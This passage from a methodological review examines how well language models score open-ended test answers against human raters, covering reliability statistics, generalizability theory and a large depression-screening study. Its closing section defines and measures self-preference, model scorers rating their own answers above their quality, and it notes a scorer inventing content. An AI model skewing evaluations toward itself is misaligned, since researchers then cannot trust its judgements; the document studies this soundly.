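| GPT-3.5-Turbo without fine-tuning, with the raters' mean | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with fine-tuning, with the raters' mean | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The fine-tuned model seems to agree with the humans better than they agree with each other. But the two comparisons aren't equivalent, because averaging two raters cancels part of their individual errors and makes the mean an easier target than either rater alone. If two raters correlate at r, a third rater of the same quality should correlate with their mean at

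r / √((1 + r) / 2)

which gives 0.91 for hostility and 0.95 for aggression. The fine-tuned model is still ahead, but only by 0.01 to 0.03, and it had learned from the same two raters' scores. Without fine-tuning, the model falls clearly short of a third human.

The fine-tuned model's average hostility scores matched the human averages, at 1.90 for the people with brain injury and 1.71 for the others, so overall it was no harsher or more lenient than the human raters.

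Lyu and colleagues also tested the models on a second sample, answers from 144 students scored by a different pair of raters. The fine-tuned models' correlations dropped by about 0.10, which the researchers attribute to differences in the raters' training or in the participants. GPT-3.5-Turbo without fine-tuning dropped too, from 0.84 to 0.66 for hostility and from 0.89 to 0.77 for aggression. It had never seen the first raters' scores, so fine-tuned models learning those raters' habits can't be the whole explanation. The new raters agreed with each other about as well as the first pair had, so something about the new answers, or about how the new raters used the scale, made the task harder for the models but not for people.

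The gap was largest for answers about how the students would respond in ambiguous situations, where the fine-tuned model correlated with the human raters at 0.54 and the raters correlated with each other at 0.78. Lyu and colleagues suggest that such answers leave more room for interpretation. That may explain why the raters agreed with each other less than usual, but not why the model agreed with them so much less.

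### Checklists of details

Some tests ask raters to check for specific details instead of judging an explanation. In the Cookie Theft test, which clinicians use to detect language problems and dementia, a person describes a drawing of a boy reaching for cookies from a tipping stool while a sink overflows. Kleiman (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*, used 22 true-or-false questions to score the descriptions, such as whether the person mentioned that the stool was tipping over. Three people scored transcripts from 25 test-takers, 12 of whom had probable Alzheimer's disease, then met with a neuropsychologist to agree on the correct answers.

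The human raters misjudged an average of 1.20 of the 22 details per transcript. Five models from 2024, all since replaced, averaged 1.25 errors when the prompt included two sample transcripts with explained answers. The five included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Kleiman found no significant difference between any of them and the human raters, but with only 25 transcripts, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference. On the other hand, the comparison favoured the humans, because they had helped decide which answers were correct.

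Humans and models also made some of the same mistakes. One participant said "the water's spilling on the floor", which mentions the water but not the overflowing sink. One of the three raters gave credit for the sink anyway, and so did every model in at least one run.

Kleiman also reports that the models were far more reliable than the humans, with ICCs of 0.89 to 0.96 against 0.35. But the human ICC measures agreement among three people, while each model's ICC measures agreement among three runs of that model with the same prompt. A person who scored the same transcripts three times would probably be consistent too.

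The human ICC of 0.35 is odd, because raters who misjudge only one detail in eighteen should arrive at similar totals. An ICC that low for the totals would require the 25 people to have mentioned almost the same number of details, which is unlikely when half of them had dementia. Kleiman may instead have calculated the coefficient on the number of errors per transcript. The low human figure would then mean that the raters made their errors on different transcripts, and the high model figures would mean that each model repeatedly made its errors on the same ones, which is a much less desirable kind of reliability.

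A checklist does not guarantee high agreement. The conference abstract *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Kleiman, Rader and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 28 people, half of whom had mild cognitive impairment. They heard a short story and retold it immediately and again after a delay. GPT-4o scored the transcripts with the same criteria as the human raters, and again the prompt included examples. The correlation with the human scores was 0.65 for immediate recall and about the same for delayed recall.

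Agreement among the human raters was also low in this study (ICC = 0.57), so even a perfect scorer could expect a correlation of only about √0.57 ≈ 0.76 with their scores. Kleiman and colleagues still consider the method premature for clinical use, because GPT-4o sometimes invented content and its scores changed between runs.

### Judgements of creativity

Creativity tests have no list of correct answers. In the study of German-speaking students who explained why a classroom had become warmer, one of the most original answers was that a supernatural being from another dimension had made the sun hotter. Goecke and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on 9,400 answers with human originality scores. On 2,682 answers it had not seen, the model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80.

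The researchers recruited the forty human raters, all German speakers, online and gave them detailed instructions. The raters' combined scores had an estimated reliability of 0.74, which limits even a perfect scorer to a correlation of about 0.86 with them. The small model therefore came close to the maximum. But it was trained and tested on answers to one question, so it may do much worse on another. The random split may also have helped it. Goecke and colleagues removed duplicate answers first, but if two students blamed the heating in slightly different words, one answer could still have been in the training set and the other in the test set.

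Kurry, Delichte and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm for neurophysiological research*, asked sixty undergraduates for longer responses. The students had five minutes to write a professor an excuse for a late paper, using pictures of hieroglyphics, a spaceship and a maze. In one story, the student was abducted in Egypt and dropped into a maze to rescue Prince Charming. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since replaced, rated every story from 1 to 5 for originality, coherence and elaboration, and the researchers added up the three ratings.

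The two models' totals had an ICC of 0.67. Two trained people also rated a random half of the stories, and the ICC between the models' scores and the mean human scores was 0.50. The data are too limited to conclude that the models share a view of creativity that people don't hold, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.51 to 0.79 between the models, and 0.18 to 0.73 between the models and people). Kurry and colleagues also give no figure for the agreement between the two people, who may have disagreed with each other just as much.

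If anything, the 0.50 overstates how closely the models agree with the human raters, because it is a consistency ICC, which ignores any overall difference in severity. The researchers used an absolute-agreement ICC only to compare the models with each other.

Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed creativity research with language models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*. They found ICCs of at least 0.80 and correlations of at least 0.70 in selected studies, but conclude that the evidence does not support using language models' scores to judge individuals.

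### Why the figures differ

| Test | Respondents | What the agreement figure covers | Scorer | Human baseline | Scorer and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind-reading stories | 1,733 | Single answers, pass or fail | GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning | Kappa above 0.7 after training | 89.4% and 92.8% |
| Hostile intentions | 86 in the test half | A person's average over 15 answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | r = 0.88 and 0.93 | r = 0.93 and 0.96 |
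| Cookie Theft | 25 | 22 details per transcript | Five models from 2024 | 1.20 errors | 1.25 errors |
| Story recall | 28 | One retelling | GPT-4o | ICC = 0.57 | r = 0.65 |
| Scientific creativity | 1,272 | Single answers | XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Reliability of 0.74 | r = 0.80 |
| Story creativity | 60, half with human scores | One story | ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged | None | ICC = 0.50 |

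Only two of the four relevant results, those for the Cookie Theft and story creativity, fit the obvious explanation that models do better with checklists than with global impressions. Story recall used a checklist but came out at 0.65, while the originality of the classroom explanations was judged by impression and reached 0.80.

The statistics are too different to show which kind of rubric produces closer agreement. An average of 1.25 errors per transcript is compatible with almost any correlation. If some people mention 8 details and others 20, an error of one detail hardly changes their order, but if everyone mentions 14 to 16, the same error changes it a lot. The best comparison would apply both kinds of rubric to the same answers. Kurry and colleagues come nearest to this. Their models and raters agreed better on elaboration (0.56), which depends partly on the amount of detail, than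 on coherence (0.41), but with 30 stories, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

The evidence for fine-tuning is much stronger, because two research teams compared fine-tuned and prompted versions of the same model on the same answers. Weaker models gained the most. GPT-4o mini rose from 79.7% to 90.5% on the mind-reading stories, while GPT-4o gained 3.4 percentage points. For hostility, Google's small Flan-T5-Large went from a correlation of 0.48 to 0.87. Part of the benefit carried over to the new sample of students, where the fine-tuned models stayed above 0.75 for hostility, compared with 0.66 for GPT-3.5-Turbo without fine-tuning.

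Putting scored examples in the prompt was less effective. Compared with using no examples, ten per story raised GPT-4o's agreement on the mind-reading test by 0.1 points, and fifty lowered it by more than a point. In the Cookie Theft study, though, two sample transcripts reduced the average number of errors from 1.58 to 1.25. These targeted details that people often misjudge, which may be why two were enough to help.

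These comparisons cannot show what the models learned. Fine-tuning could teach a model to apply the rubric, to imitate particular raters, or to expect that most people fail a certain story. All three would raise agreement on further answers from the same study, but only the first would reliably help with a new test. The gains were also measured on models from 2024 and earlier. A current model may need less help from fine-tuning, as GPT-4o already did compared with GPT-4o mini.

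The number of answers behind each score could explain much of the remaining difference in agreement. The correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 for the hostility questionnaire were calculated from averages over fifteen answers, while the 0.80 for scientific creativity was calculated from single answers. If a scorer's errors on separate answers are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in an average of fifteen has a standard deviation of 1/√15 ≈ 0.26 points, so a scorer can be unreliable on each answer and still rank people well.

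Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest that agreement rises when more answers are averaged. They calculated separate averages over the five ambiguous, five intentional and five accidental situations, for people with and without brain injury. For hostility, all six resulting correlations were lower than the same group's correlation over all fifteen situations. But the three kinds of situation also differ in content, and agreement between the human raters did not rise as regularly with the number of answers. None of the six studies reports agreement on both single answers and totals for the same test, a comparison that would isolate the effect of averaging.

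The distinction affects how the scores can be used. A claim that a language model understood one story depends on a single answer, and the high correlations from the hostility questionnaire do not support it. A comparison of two models over fifty stories can tolerate many more random errors.

### Judging scores by outside criteria

All these figures treat the human score as correct, but sometimes it isn't. Kleiman's raters made an average of 5.7 errors across the 25 transcripts when judging whether people had described the boy reaching for the cookies, while GPT-4o made two. Kleiman could identify these errors only because the raters had later worked out a consensus. If the study had used one rater's original scores as the standard, many of GPT-4o's correct decisions would have counted as errors.

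Another way to test a scorer is to check whether its scores predict something that neither it nor the human raters decided, such as a diagnosis. Kleiman, Rader and colleagues did this for story recall, using the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each set of scores separated healthy from impaired people. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen healthy person scores higher than a randomly chosen impaired one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-4o's scores separated the groups better for immediate recall (0.77, against 0.64 for the human scores), but the human scores did better for delayed recall (0.75, against 0.66 for GPT-4o's).

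With fourteen people in each group, both differences may be due to chance. Still, they illustrate why the two standards can lead to different conclusions. GPT-4o's correlation with the human raters was practically the same on both tasks, so it could not be used to predict which scores would separate the groups better.

The story creativity scores did poorly by this standard. They correlated at 0.17 with a test in which people name unrelated nouns and at −0.03 with a questionnaire about real-life creative activities and achievements, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Kurry and colleagues did not intend the task as a new creativity test and caution against treating the result as evidence against the task. Without the same correlations for the human scores, it is also impossible to tell whether the scorers or the task is responsible for the weak correlations.

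Personality researchers more often compare model scores with outside criteria, such as self-reports, because people can describe their own traits. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models rate the Big Five traits from streams of thought and daily video diaries, without scored examples. The models' ratings matched people's self-reports at least as well as ratings by other people typically do, and the average of the seven models did best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, they predicted whether people had received a diagnosis or sought treatment.

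Results are much weaker for other material. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since replaced, to rate people's personalities from two years of Facebook posts. Even after averaging over models and years and correcting for errors in the self-reports, the correlations between ratings and self-reports ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. A correlation of 0.31 means the ratings account for about 10% of the differences between people in openness.

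The scorers may not be to blame for this, because an outside criterion tests both the scorer and the text. People choose what to post on Facebook, and much of it may have little to do with their personality. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, a follow-up with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and four other models, describes diaries in which participants spoke for about a minute on the day's most significant event, including how they had behaved and felt. The average entry was only 120 words long, but nearly all of it concerned the person. For uninformative Facebook posts, agreement with human raters is a better test of the scorer, because the raters read the same posts as the model and the comparison would show whether anyone could have done better.

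Researchers can also compare scoring methods by checking the scores against self-reports. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that scores were closer to self-reports the more customised the model was, and that models without task-specific training did worst. This is consistent with the results from comparing fine-tuned models with human raters. It has the same weakness, however, if the customised models were trained on the same kind of self-reports.

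### Keeping the scores that add information

Watson, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) use no human scores in *Augmenting Rating-Scale Measures with Text-Derived Items*. In their method, Information-Determined Scoring, a model scores each text in several ways, and the researchers keep the version that provides the most information about the trait.

The researchers tested the method on depression with 693 upper-secondary students in China. Each student wrote an essay, completed twelve sentences and answered 20 rating-scale questions, of which the researchers kept 19. DeepSeek-V3.1, which newer models have since replaced, scored each of the thirteen texts from 1 to 5 with four different prompts. One prompt asked for a comparison with a typical student, another for the level of clinical concern, a third for agreement with a statement about the student's emotional state, and the last for a choice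 among descriptions of emotional content. Scoring thirteen texts with four prompts produced 52 candidate items.

To choose among them, Watson and colleagues used item response theory, which models the probability of each answer as a function of a person's position θ on the trait. The information that a yes-or-no item provides at θ is

I(θ) = a² × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ))

Here P(θ) is the probability that a person at trait level θ says yes, and a is how steeply this probability rises with the trait. An item that depressed and healthy students answer alike has an a near 0 and provides almost no information. An item that nearly everyone at a given trait level answers the same way provides little information at that level. The test's total information is the sum of the information from its items, and the standard error of a person's estimated trait level is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that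 total.

The researchers first fitted the model to the 19 rating-scale questions. They then added each candidate in turn, holding the values for the original questions fixed so that the meaning of the scale could not shift. They kept the most informative candidate from each text, and three of the four prompts produced at least one of these.

In a held-out group of 231 students, the thirteen model-scored items provided as much information as up to 6.3 average rating-scale questions. In simulated tests that chose each next question based on earlier answers, 46.3% of students' scores had a standard error of 0.3 or less after ten questions when the model-scored items were included, compared with 35.5% without them. The new scores also explained about three percentage points more of the variation in answers to a separate question about suicidal intent.

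The gain is real, but writing an essay and finishing twelve sentences takes far longer than ticking seven more boxes. The method therefore makes most sense where the text already exists, as with therapy transcripts or diaries.

A more basic objection is that information about the trait is only information about whatever the original questionnaire measures. If the questionnaire does not separate depression from tiredness, the method will favour prompts that detect tiredness. An item can also be informative for reasons unrelated to what the student meant. For example, if depressed students wrote shorter essays and the scorer's ratings depended on length, the method would still select the item. A comparison with human ratings might reveal this, which is a reason to use both standards where possible.

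Whether agreement with human raters should outweigh predictive accuracy depends on what the score measures. A 2 on a Strange Story means that the answer contains a particular explanation, which can be checked by comparing the answer with the rubric. Careful human raters are the right authority on that, preferably several who discuss their disagreements, as Kleiman's did. A depression score describes the person who wrote the text, so a scorer that predicts symptoms or diagnoses better than human raters do would be the better instrument, even if it disagrees with them.

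Criteria of this second kind are hard to find when the respondent is a language model, because a model has no diagnosis or diary. Watson and colleagues created an artificial criterion by assigning depression levels to 3,000 fictional students and having GPT-4o mini write their essays and sentences without mentioning depression directly. With these texts, the model-scored items were worth up to 16.0 rating-scale questions, compared with 6.3 for the real students. One likely reason is that GPT-4o mini wrote each text to fit an assigned level, whereas real students write about many other things. Researchers can use assigned roles to check whether a scorer recovers a known trait level, but they can't do this for a model that answers without a role, because it has no assigned level.

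## How much of a score comes from the choice of scorer?

In a test called MindEval, language models act as counsellors to a simulated patient for ten turns, and a scorer rates each session from 1 to 5 for qualities such as empathy and safety. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) used the same five models as counsellors and as scorers. As a counsellor, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.51 when Llama 3.3 70B was the scorer and 3.39 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. Both scorers rated the same sessions, so the 1.12-point difference comes entirely from the scorers, and a researcher who had used only one of them could not have noticed it.

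### Splitting the variance of scores

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues presented in a 1972 book, divides the differences among scores into parts with separate causes. If several scorers rate every respondent with several prompts, researchers can estimate how much variance each cause adds. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Source of variance | What it means | Variance |
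|---|---|---|
| Respondent | Some respondents give better answers | 4.0 |
| Scorer | Some scorers are more lenient | 2.0 |
| Prompt | Some wordings produce higher scores | 0.5 |
| Respondent × scorer | Scorers differ over which respondents are better | 1.5 |
| Respondent × prompt | Wordings differ over which respondents come out better | 0.5 |
| Scorer × prompt | A wording makes one scorer more lenient than another | 0.5 |
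| Remainder | Three-way interaction and chance variation between runs | 1.0 |

The dependability coefficient is the share of the variance that belongs to the respondents:

dependability = respondent variance / (respondent variance + error variance)

For one scorer with one prompt, all the other rows count as error, so dependability is 4/10 = 0.40. The generalizability coefficient is used when only the ranking of respondents matters. Like the consistency ICC, it ignores differences in leniency, so it leaves out the rows for scorer, prompt and scorer × prompt and equals 4/(4 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.57.

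Averaging over several scorers divides the variance in every row that involves the scorer by the number of scorers, and averaging over prompts does the same for the rows that involve the prompt. With four ratings per answer, using four scorers and one prompt would raise dependability to 0.64 in this example, while using one scorer and four prompts would raise it only to 0.49.

Many studies check only whether a scorer gives the same score when it runs again. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show how much this check can overstate reliability. Five runs of the same model and prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. But the generalizability coefficient for a single run was 0.74 once other models and prompts counted as sources of error, and dependability was 0.67. Using all five runs raised the generalizability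 coefficient only to 0.78, while using one run from each of three models raised it to 0.87. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the calculation and are not estimates for real scorers. The simulation also shows a limit of generalizability theory, because the simulated models all gave higher scores to longer answers and the analysis counted part of this shared bias as real differences between respondents.

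The same model can score the same answer differently from one run to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini across 50 ratings of the same answers. Differences between runs accounted for 45% of the variance across the two models, both of which have since been replaced.

### 880 scorers for the same interviews

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) is the largest test of how much the choice of scorer matters. It used 189 interviews in which adults talked to an animated interviewer. Before the interviews, they completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about how often eight symptoms of depression had bothered them in the past two weeks. Totals run from 0 to 24, and 10 or more counts as a positive screen. Fifty-seven people (30%) screened positive.

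Lin asked language models to estimate the PHQ-8 scores from the transcripts, and varied these choices:

- the model (11 open models with 1 to 21 billion parameters)
- the instruction (five versions, including one that asked for a psychiatrist's judgement and one that counted only symptoms the person had reported)
- the transcript (with or without the interviewer's words)
- the answer (a digit or letter for each symptom, or one overall total)
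- the rule for turning the model's answer probabilities into a score

The combinations gave 880 scorers, since Lin treated each one as a separate scorer. For the 330 that added up ratings of the eight symptoms and used the full range of answer probabilities, the variance split as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model × answer format | 15.8% |
| Person | 10.5% |
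| Person × model | 8.1% |
| Instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Everything else | 22.0% |

The choice of model explained nearly three times as much of the variance as stable differences between people. Dependability was 0.11 for one model with one instruction and one format, and averaging over all models, instructions and formats raised it only to 0.55. The ranking of people was much more reliable. With both versions of the transcript averaged, the generalizability coefficient was 0.37 for one combination of model, instruction and format, and 0.85 for the average of all combinations.

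Screening depends on the level of a score, because a person either reaches the cutoff of 10 or doesn't. Lin counted a scorer as acceptably accurate if its AUC for separating people with positive and negative screens was at least 0.70. Two scorers that met this standard disagreed on about 40% of people on average. Two scorers that each marked 30% of people as positive at random would disagree on about 42%.

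The comparison with random picking makes the scorers look worse than they were, because most of the disagreement came from some scorers flagging more people than others. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, in their typical set-ups, ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. But out of 100 people, of whom 30 would have positive screens, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Such differences in the number flagged accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement. When Lin made the scorers flag equal numbers of people, the acceptably accurate ones disagreed about 18% of people. That is still a lot for a clinic with a fixed number of appointments, since two scorers would fill 30% of the places with different people.

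Some of the choices that affected the scores had nothing to do with depression. In one format, the letter A stood for "not at all" and D for "nearly every day". Reversing the letters shifted the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points across the models, and by as much as 85. Running a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B on different software changed a median of 21% of its decisions. The instruction to count only reported symptoms lowered the share flagged by a median of 27 points, which is less surprising because it changes what the scorer has to judge.

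Lin fixed the main analysis in advance and repeated it on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory. In these interviews, model choice explained 26.2% of the variance and stable differences between people explained 13.0%. Acceptably accurate scorers again disagreed on 40% of the people.

### Would a careful analyst avoid the problem?

An obvious reply is that no sensible analyst would use reversed letters or a model that can barely do the task. Lin therefore repeated the comparison with stricter sets of scorers:

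| Scorers included | Number | Average disagreement between two scorers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 880 | 44% |
| AUC of at least 0.70 | 540 | 40% |
| One neutral set-up per model | 11 | 32% |
| "Defensible core" | 44 | 31% |
| AUC, sensitivity and specificity all at least 0.70 | 75 | 12% |

The defensible core contains only set-ups that an analyst could justify without knowing the results. These set-ups used either a plain instruction or a psychiatrist's instruction, took answers in digits and summed the scores for the eight symptoms. Good prompting reduced the disagreement by less than a third.

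However, the core still includes all 11 models, and its AUCs go as low as 0.61. A careful analyst might well have dropped the weakest models, and Lin gives no figure for good prompts combined with strong models only. But the results for individual models suggest that dropping the weakest would not have solved the problem. The four models with the highest median AUCs, from 0.81 to 0.85, flagged a median of 14%, 24%, 33% and 67% of people. These medians cover all of a model's set-ups, including the poor ones, but an analyst who chose among the four by AUC alone could still have ended up with a badly placed threshold.

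Disagreement fell to 12% only when Lin also required good sensitivity and specificity, the shares of people with positive and negative screens, respectively, that a scorer classifies correctly. This requirement excludes scorers that flag far too many or far too few people. Applying it requires people's actual screening results, which many studies of model scorers don't have, so the analyst in the objection can avoid the problem only by collecting them.

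Some checks need no correct answers, but they vary in usefulness. Internal consistency is how closely the ratings of the eight symptoms correlate with each other, and psychologists usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha. The median alpha was an excellent 0.91, but alpha was unrelated to AUC across scorers (a rank correlation of 0.02). A model that forms one overall impression of a person and repeats it for sleep, appetite and concentration will have a high alpha whether or not the impression is right.

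Agreement between different wordings of the instruction predicted AUC much better, with a rank correlation of 0.71, as did agreement between repeated runs, at 0.76. These checks can therefore help detect a poor scorer, but neither identifies the best one. For each model, Lin chose the set-up whose scores agreed most across wordings. In the new interviews, this set-up beat a fixed neutral one in only five of the 11 models.

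### Resetting the threshold

If leniency causes most of the disagreement, calibrating the scorers on a small sample should remove much of it. In an analysis added after the main results were known, Lin drew 40 people at random, used their questionnaire scores to select scorers, and moved each scorer's cut-off until it flagged about as many of the 40 as had screened positive. For everyone else, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between scorers fell from 40% to 20%.

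Since 70% of people had negative screens, a program that flagged nobody would have been 70% accurate. The original scorers did worse than that, and the recalibrated ones did five points better. Recalibration also lowered median sensitivity from 83% to 56%, so many scorers became more accurate overall while missing more of the people with positive screens. A different cut-off, chosen to keep at least 80% of the positive screens in the calibration sample, gave a sensitivity of 78% in the remaining people, but accuracy was only 68% and disagreement was 27%.

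Moving a cut-off cannot change how a scorer ranks people, so disagreement stayed near the 18% found when scorers had to choose equal numbers. The corrections also did not always carry over to the new interviews. Subtracting each scorer's average error on the first set of interviews reduced the median share flagged from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had positive screens. Cut-offs matched to the number of positive screens came closer, at 37%.

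Another option is deferral, in which the models decide only the cases they agree on and leave the rest to a person. Lin required at least 80% of the recalibrated scorers to agree. They then decided 71% of cases, and the accuracy of their majority decision rose from 78% to 86%. But the cases they decided were also easier, because they included, on average, 82 of the 104 people with negative screens and only 24 of the 45 with positive screens. Flagging nobody would have been right for 70% of the full group and 77% of the decided cases, so the majority's lead over flagging nobody grew only from about eight points to nine.

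### Human raters and other respondents

Lin could use only models small enough to run locally, because the interviews were confidential, and these models answered without written reasoning. Larger models ranked people better, and the leading commercial models may depend less on the set-up. The criterion was a self-report questionnaire, not a diagnosis. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so we can't tell whether the models disagreed more than trained people would have. The respondents were people, and language models' answers may vary in different ways.

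The best evidence comparing models with human raters comes from essay scoring. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had 30 students of Chinese each write two stories and two emails. Two trained exam raters and seven models scored the 120 texts. The models, all since replaced, ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the models.

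The models in this study hardly differed in average leniency. Based on the published variances, these differences accounted for 4% of the variance in the story scores and none in the email scores, although differences in leniency that changed from task to task added another 7% and 14%. The models disagreed mostly about individual students. This disagreement, together with chance variation, made up 40% of the variance for stories and 30% for emails, compared with 18% and 12% for the human raters.

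Song and colleagues' results may differ from Lin's because they gave the models a detailed rubric and sample texts with scores, which would help the models score at the same level. But they also used more capable models, which may explain the difference instead. The comparison with people somewhat favors the people, because two raters trained for the same exam have more in common than seven models from three companies. Song and colleagues also found that one human rater and two models together were more reliable than three models.

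For language models as respondents, the counselling test is more relevant. Zhu and colleagues report that the choice of scorer accounts for over 94% of the variance in a respondent's average score. This figure is not comparable with the 30.0% in the depression study, which concerns single scores. The variances for GPT-5.2 as a counsellor show why:

| Source | Variance of one score | Variance of an average over 50 sessions |
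|---|---|---|
| Simulated patient | 0.021 | 0.0004 |
| Counsellor's replies, when repeated | 0.047 | 0.0009 |
| Scorer | 0.132 | 0.1320 |
| Remainder | 0.207 | 0.0041 |
| Scorer's share | 32% | 96% |

When one scorer rates all 50 sessions, averaging the scores divides every source of variance by 50 except the variance due to the scorer. Adding sessions therefore makes the average more precise but no less dependent on who scored it.

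This analysis covers one counsellor at a time, so it leaves out the differences between counsellors. A rough calculation from the published averages includes them. Across all five counsellors, the counsellor accounts for 62% of the variance in average scores, the scorer for 16% and their interaction for 22%. Without Qwen 2.5 7B, by far the weakest counsellor, the shares are 40%, 25% and 35%. The choice of scorer therefore matters more when the respondents are more alike, and researchers often want to compare models that are very similar.

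The scorers again agreed more on rankings than on score levels, and four of the five put the counsellors in the same order. On MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot questions, three different models came first depending on the scorer.

### Testing the scorer like an exam

Generalizability theory describes a set of scorers as a whole. To examine scorers individually, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) adapts item response theory, which Watson and colleagues applied to depression scores. In this adaptation, the answer to be scored takes the place of the student in an exam, and several versions of the scoring prompt take the place of the questions.

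They used the graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969 for ratings with ordered levels. It gives the probability that an answer of quality θ receives a score of at least k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

The threshold β_k is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring k or higher, and α is how sharply the prompt separates better answers from worse ones. If an answer has a quality of 1, α is 2, and the threshold for full marks is 0.5, the probability of full marks is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. If a typo in the prompt raises the threshold to 1.5, the probability falls to 0.27, although the answer is the same.

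Choi and colleagues compared each original prompt with three slightly altered versions, which contained typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. From the fitted model they calculated two measures:

- Prompt consistency is the stability of the link between scores and quality. For each version of the prompt, the researchers grouped the answers by score and calculated how much the estimated quality varied within the groups. They then divided the standard deviation of these four results by their mean. Lower is better, and up to 0.10 counted as a pass.
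- Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. At least 0.70 counted as a pass.

Choi and colleagues' procedure compares a scorer with human raters only after these tests. If a typo can change the scores, a match with human ratings may hold only for one exact wording, and a mismatch may come from noise or a different standard of quality. Testing consistency first helps separate these explanations. In practice, though, they reported the human comparison for every scorer, including those that had failed the tests.

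They tested seven models, all since replaced, on 14 criteria for texts, such as the coherence of a summary, and six for images. No model passed any of the image criteria. GPT-4o passed the most text criteria, with six. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed three, GPT-4o mini two (the relevance and coherence of summaries), Qwen3-235B two, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout one each, and Qwen3-30B none.

A scorer can pass these checks and still score answers wrongly. If a typo in the prompt made a scorer take one point off every answer, the groups of answers would stay the same, and the measure of prompt consistency would still be 0, a perfect result. The measure would therefore miss the kind of shift that caused most of the disagreement in the depression study. Marginal reliability can be high even when a scorer has a stable but mistaken idea of quality, because θ is the quality of an answer as that scorer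 perceives it. On images, marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, while the correlations with human ratings were close to zero.

All seven models had low marginal reliability, from 0.34 to 0.53, when they rated whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. This is probably because nearly all the replies were understandable, so the scores had little room to vary. The same lack of variation lowers kappa on easy tests such as the Strange Stories.

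The comparison with human ratings is also limited. Choi and colleagues measured how far the distribution of a scorer's quality estimates was from the distribution based on human ratings, but these distributions can match even if the scorer and the human raters disagree about every answer. The ordinary correlations, which compare scores answer by answer, were only 0.2 to 0.5 for texts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) adds that studies of this kind do not test whether people and models find the same answers hard to score.

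Better instructions helped some scorers. When Choi and colleagues described the criteria for chatbot replies in more detail, GPT-4o's prompt-consistency value for naturalness improved from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking it to reason before scoring brought the value down to 0.01. For GPT-4o mini, however, adding the reasoning step to the detailed instructions worsened consistency on all five criteria. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) also found, across several tasks and languages, that the effect of the prompting strategy depended on the scorer. The strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while its interaction with the scorer explained 5.6%. A prompt that worked well in a published study may therefore need to be rechecked before it is used with another model.

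## Do model scorers favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a scorer's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of its model family, higher than their quality warrants. High marks for its own answers aren't enough to show this, because the answers may be better or the scorer may be unable to judge the task. For example, if a model misinterprets the story about Jim's stolen paddle when answering, it will probably make the same mistake when scoring and accept the wrong explanation regardless of who wrote it. It favours its own answer only if it gives that answer more points than an equally wrong one from another model.

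### From raw gaps to controlled comparisons

The simplest measure is the raw score gap, the average score a scorer gives its own answers minus the average it gives other models' answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, object that a good model will have a positive gap without any bias. Their DBG score instead subtracts a "gold" judgement, which stands in for the true quality of an answer, from the score the model gives that answer. This removes the effect of quality, but in direct scoring it can mistake general leniency for self-preference, as these invented averages on a seven-point scale show:

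| | Scorer's own answers | Other models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer's average | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Gold average | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Overrating | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The scorer rates its own answers 1.0 point higher than the other answers, but its own answers are half a point better. It also rates its own answers 1.0 point above the gold judgements, but it overrates the other answers by half a point too. Its self-preference is the difference between these two overratings, 0.5 points.

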